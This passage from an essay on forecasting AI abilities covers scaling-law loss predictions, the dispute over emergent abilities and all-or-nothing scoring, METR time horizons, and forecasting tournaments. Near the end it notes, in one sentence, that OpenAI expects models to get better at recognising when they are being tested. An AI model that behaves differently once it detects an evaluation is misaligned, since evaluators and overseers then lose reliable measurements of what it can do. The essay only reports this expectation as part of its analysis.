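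OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used such a curve to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, based on models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Like Clairaut's forecast of the comet, this prediction relied on earlier cases and a regular law.

The same report shows how much harder it is to forecast abilities. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly accurately. But on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did far better.

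### Did abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that large models have a highly predictable loss but unpredictable specific abilities. One example was three-digit addition in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got almost every sum wrong, the version with 13 billion got about 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent right. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. This definition concerns only the trend observer, and it is looser than either weak or strong emergence.

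Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, about 0.1 per cent of its answers will be correct. At 0.8 the figure is 11 per cent, at 0.9 it is 35 per cent, and at 0.95 it is 60 per cent. The accuracy per token may therefore improve steadily while a researcher who scores only whole answers sees almost none correct and then a sudden rise.

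Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps in ability on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which can make steady progress look abrupt. When they rescored the models' arithmetic to give partial credit, the improvement became smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict enough scoring methods.

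Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that a jump in a score doesn't prove a jump inside the model. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. One wrong digit in an account number can send a bank transfer to the wrong account. A forecaster also has to find the smooth measure before the ability appears, whereas Schaeffer and his co-authors already knew which tasks the larger models had mastered.

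Developers have long since replaced the models in this dispute, but its arithmetic still applies to the long tasks that models attempt today. If a proof needs 200 steps and each is right with probability 0.98, about 2 per cent of attempts succeed. At 0.99 the share is 13 per cent, and at 0.995 it is 37 per cent. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, because they can check and repair their steps, but a small gain in reliability could still turn a model that rarely finishes a hard proof into one that often does.

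Later work has shown that smaller models are only sometimes a good guide to the abilities of larger ones. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho pooled published data on how performance on particular tasks changes with scale, and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Extrapolation can therefore work, but the forecaster needs a reason to think that the ability in question scales predictably.

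### Which abilities came at which loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of loss since 2022. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, matches some levels of loss, there called log-perplexity, with the abilities that appeared at them:

| Loss | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
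| about 0.76 | A model of 2026 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own computer code, so they aren't comparable with the figures from Hoffmann's formula. They correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the token that actually came next. The difference between 40 and 47 per cent doesn't suggest mathematical discovery.

Pachocki agrees that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a blunter comment from Yudkowsky, that "[n]ot one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where on the curve. This is hard to verify, but OpenAI had more data than anyone else and does not claim to have made such a prediction.

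Some of the most important advances also do not show up in the loss. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and could do far more. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before they answer.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models whose parameters anyone can download. He found that newer models scored higher on an index of many tests than older ones with the same loss. Scores at equal loss rose about 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models, which implies that roughly half of the progress would have continued even if the loss had stopped falling. He is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in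 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss predicted by scaling laws can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### When the loss itself broke its trend

In 2026 even pretraining loss, the predictable quantity, surprised people who extrapolated its past trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, it would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, getting there around the start of 2030, but it reached 0.76 by the autumn of 2026.

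This doesn't refute the scaling laws, which describe how the loss depends on model size and training text for a given method. The trend over time also depends on when a company invests and how good its methods are. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the work. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the break could not have been predicted from the curve alone, though an engineer inside OpenAI might have seen it coming.

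Part of the pattern may also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. OpenAI made that change well before 2026, so it could have distorted the slow early trend but can't by itself explain the later break.

It is also unclear how much abilities have improved with the faster fall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, about why two indexes of ability show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can gain a great deal by writing out a long chain of reasoning, but the loss measures prediction one token at a time and doesn't capture how well the model uses such a chain.

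### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Other forecasters have tried to predict the abilities directly. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT made language models famous, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled so far. Four of them concerned AI tests, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened:

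| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. An event with a forecast probability of 2.3 per cent should happen about one time in 43, so a single such surprise proves little. Four better-than-expected results in a row are stronger evidence of a shared error in the forecasts, though they aren't independent, because the same advances improved all of them.

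The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated progress in AI. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute warns that many questions favored these methods because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

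A trend observer had the best chance of answering the AI questions that had a common measure and a record of past scores. The Olympiad was harder to forecast because no model was close to a medal in 2022, and extrapolating from repeated failures only predicts more failure. As with GPT-3's additions, the all-or-nothing result hid any progress the models were making.

### Longer tasks

A better trend to extend became available in March 2025, when METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model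 works for two hours.

By this measure, the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the long-run doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at 196 days. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about nine hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had by then reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend observer would have correctly predicted that models would complete much longer tasks, but the forecast would have been too low by a factor of three.

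Several measures indicate that progress sped up around 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and tentatively attributes it to reasoning models. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. The pace has not slowed so far, but the prediction could still come true in 2027.

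Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, made a more precise forecast early in 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) reports a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low. But the 27 hours measured in November is close to the original median. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over. Still, the forecast allowed for more than one rate of progress and has held up well.

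The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed a panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, contains a less successful forecast. It used a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

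The panel's longer-range forecast also implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that models would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours and 6 minutes. If this stricter horizon grows at the same pace as the other, models would reach eight hours in about five months at the recent rate, or nine months at the older one. The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

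### How much does a time horizon mean?

The measurements are uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a METR estimate that ranged from 5 to 66 hours for a single model. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

A more basic doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work. A computer can check their answers, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. METR's tests at the time suggested a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks several times as long. Naam's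 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that horizons extrapolated from tests are 33 to 41 times as long as those based on such company data.

Naam's comparison shows that a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for three days. Models do worse on real work than on the tests, but they are improving at both. In seven months, success on OpenAI's own tasks doubled, and success on those of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

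The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

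This looks like another sudden ability, but some of the jump may come from giving no credit for partly correct projects. If every project consisted of ten equally difficult parts, all of which had to be right, the scores would correspond to a success rate per part of 69 per cent in 2025 and 92 per cent in 2026. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but an agent that already did most parts of a project well in 2025 would still have scored close to zero, and anyone who saw only that score would have thought it useless.

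Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally*, concludes from such cases that no available measure of AI ability has even intervals. A one-unit change in the loss, a test score or the time horizon may not mean the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. He adds that several measures may speed up together because they share a flaw. A forecaster could therefore predict precisely that the horizon will reach 100 hours without knowing what a model with that horizon could do.

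### An unfamiliar order

The order in which people acquire these abilities was a poor guide to the order in which models did. Models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Three months later, the best agent could finish only one in forty freelance projects, though professionals with no special gift for mathematics had been paid to complete many of them.

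The contrast grew in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the distances between points in a plane. In November an AI-generated proof settled how fast computers can multiply very large grids of numbers, and the answer surprised many researchers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared the same month. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits it to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

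Yet in METR's tests of the same month, models did poorly at some work that its staff do every week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to OpenAI's report on research, agents there succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

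Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why we should expect this. They argue that intelligence covers countless goals and environments, with no correct way to weigh them, so minds don't fit on the single scale that many forecasts assume, with today's AI below humans and a superintelligence above them. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in understanding pictures, while another scores 60 in both. They are equal if the two subjects count equally, but the first is ahead if mathematics counts double, and the second is ahead if pictures do.

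Human brains and upbringing tend to make skills come together, so someone who wins a mathematics medal can be relied on to count the chairs in a room. A language model has a different structure and training, so it may have a hard skill but lack an easy one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore caution that an absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks broad abilities, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack them. They also caution against inferring broad abilities from a high score on an IQ test.

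They support this with the example of image-recognition programs, which can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that no person would notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. The programs do much the same job as human vision but work differently, so they make different mistakes.

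Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, which works only because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This is compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, since they say a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. How weakly they are correlated has to be measured. Current tests probably make the correlations look stronger than they are, because most consist of problems with answers that are easy to mark.

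This also helps to explain why experts can watch models settle famous problems and still give distant dates for human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. The date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets this standard, so a forecaster may expect superhuman AI mathematicians now but not expect AI to meet the standard in every occupation until decades later.

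### Better and worse placed than an observer of evolution

Anyone forecasting AI has large advantages over the imaginary observers of the early Earth. Developers can train hundreds of small models under controlled conditions, as Hoffmann's team did, whereas the history of life on Earth has happened only once. They can also inspect every parameter of a model at every moment of its training. This access has been of limited help so far, because nobody can tell from the parameters what a model will be able to do. But it lets researchers measure progress that an all-or-nothing score would hide.

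The most important advantage may be that minds already exist, so forecasters have names for many of the abilities to watch for. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute could ask about the International Mathematical Olympiad because the competition had existed since 1959. Models also learn from human writing, which gives forecasters a reason to look for human abilities in them. This advantage will shrink if models develop abilities that no human has and nobody has named.

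In other ways, AI is harder to forecast than the evolution of Lenski's bacteria. Conditions in his flasks stayed the same, which helped the fitness curve to hold, but AI developers keep changing their methods. Reasoning models altered the trend in 2024, and a burst of pretraining altered it again in 2026. METR's time-horizon series goes back only to 2019, and its longest trend depends on a few leading models. OpenAI notes that the tests of GPT-3's day were largely exhausted by GPT-4, and it expects later models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

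Much of the best evidence is also secret. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) reports that the study estimated abilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI itself. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

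If the estimate is roughly right, AI's abilities have become one of the causes of their own growth, so Yudkowsky's warning about trends whose causes change applies here. Evolution has also had periods when abilities contributed to their own growth, but a forecaster of AI has to allow for one that is still under way.

### What forecasters can do about it

The dispute over sudden abilities suggests better ways to test small models before training a large one. Developers can use scores that give partial credit, such as the share of steps that are right. They can also repeat each test many more times, since a rare success may be the earliest sign of an ability. If a small model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, a researcher who makes 100 attempts has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a success, while one who makes 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. Developers can use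 such tests to spot some abilities early but not to rule others out, because scaling on particular tasks is often irregular and an ability that small models lack completely may still appear in the large one.

For quantities with a historical record, the tournament suggests starting from the trend and departing from it only for a stated reason. It also suggests taking the median of many people's forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reached compatible conclusions from a much longer history. It found that predicted dates for human-level AI were widely scattered, with no visible difference between experts and other people, and that predictions based on explicit models did better than those based on judgement. Forecasts of these dates remain unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the AI researchers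 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a way to test a trend whose causes nobody fully understands. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the trend would still have held. By this test, the long-run growth of time horizons deserves more trust than the doubling time of 3.6 months. The long-run growth would probably have survived the failure of any one company, because several were competing. The doubling time might have been much longer if developers had discovered reasoning models two years later.

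A forecaster who takes both the recent pace and the older one seriously will give a wide range. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon a year later would be about 270 hours (almost seven working weeks) at the recent pace and about 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) at the older one. Allowing for measurement error, or for a pace faster or slower than both, would widen the range further. Cotra's range for 2026 was about as wide in proportion, and it contained the result.

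Trends in loss can also help developers plan, even though they don't reveal which abilities are coming. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what they will be. From 0.76, that is five or six months away at the 2026 rate and about three years away at the earlier rate. It is usually easier to predict what will happen than when, but this forecast gives a rough date for unknown abilities. It is too vague to deserve much credit as a prediction, but developers can decide now to search a model broadly for unexpected abilities once its loss reaches 0.70, and to let nobody put it to use until the search is finished.
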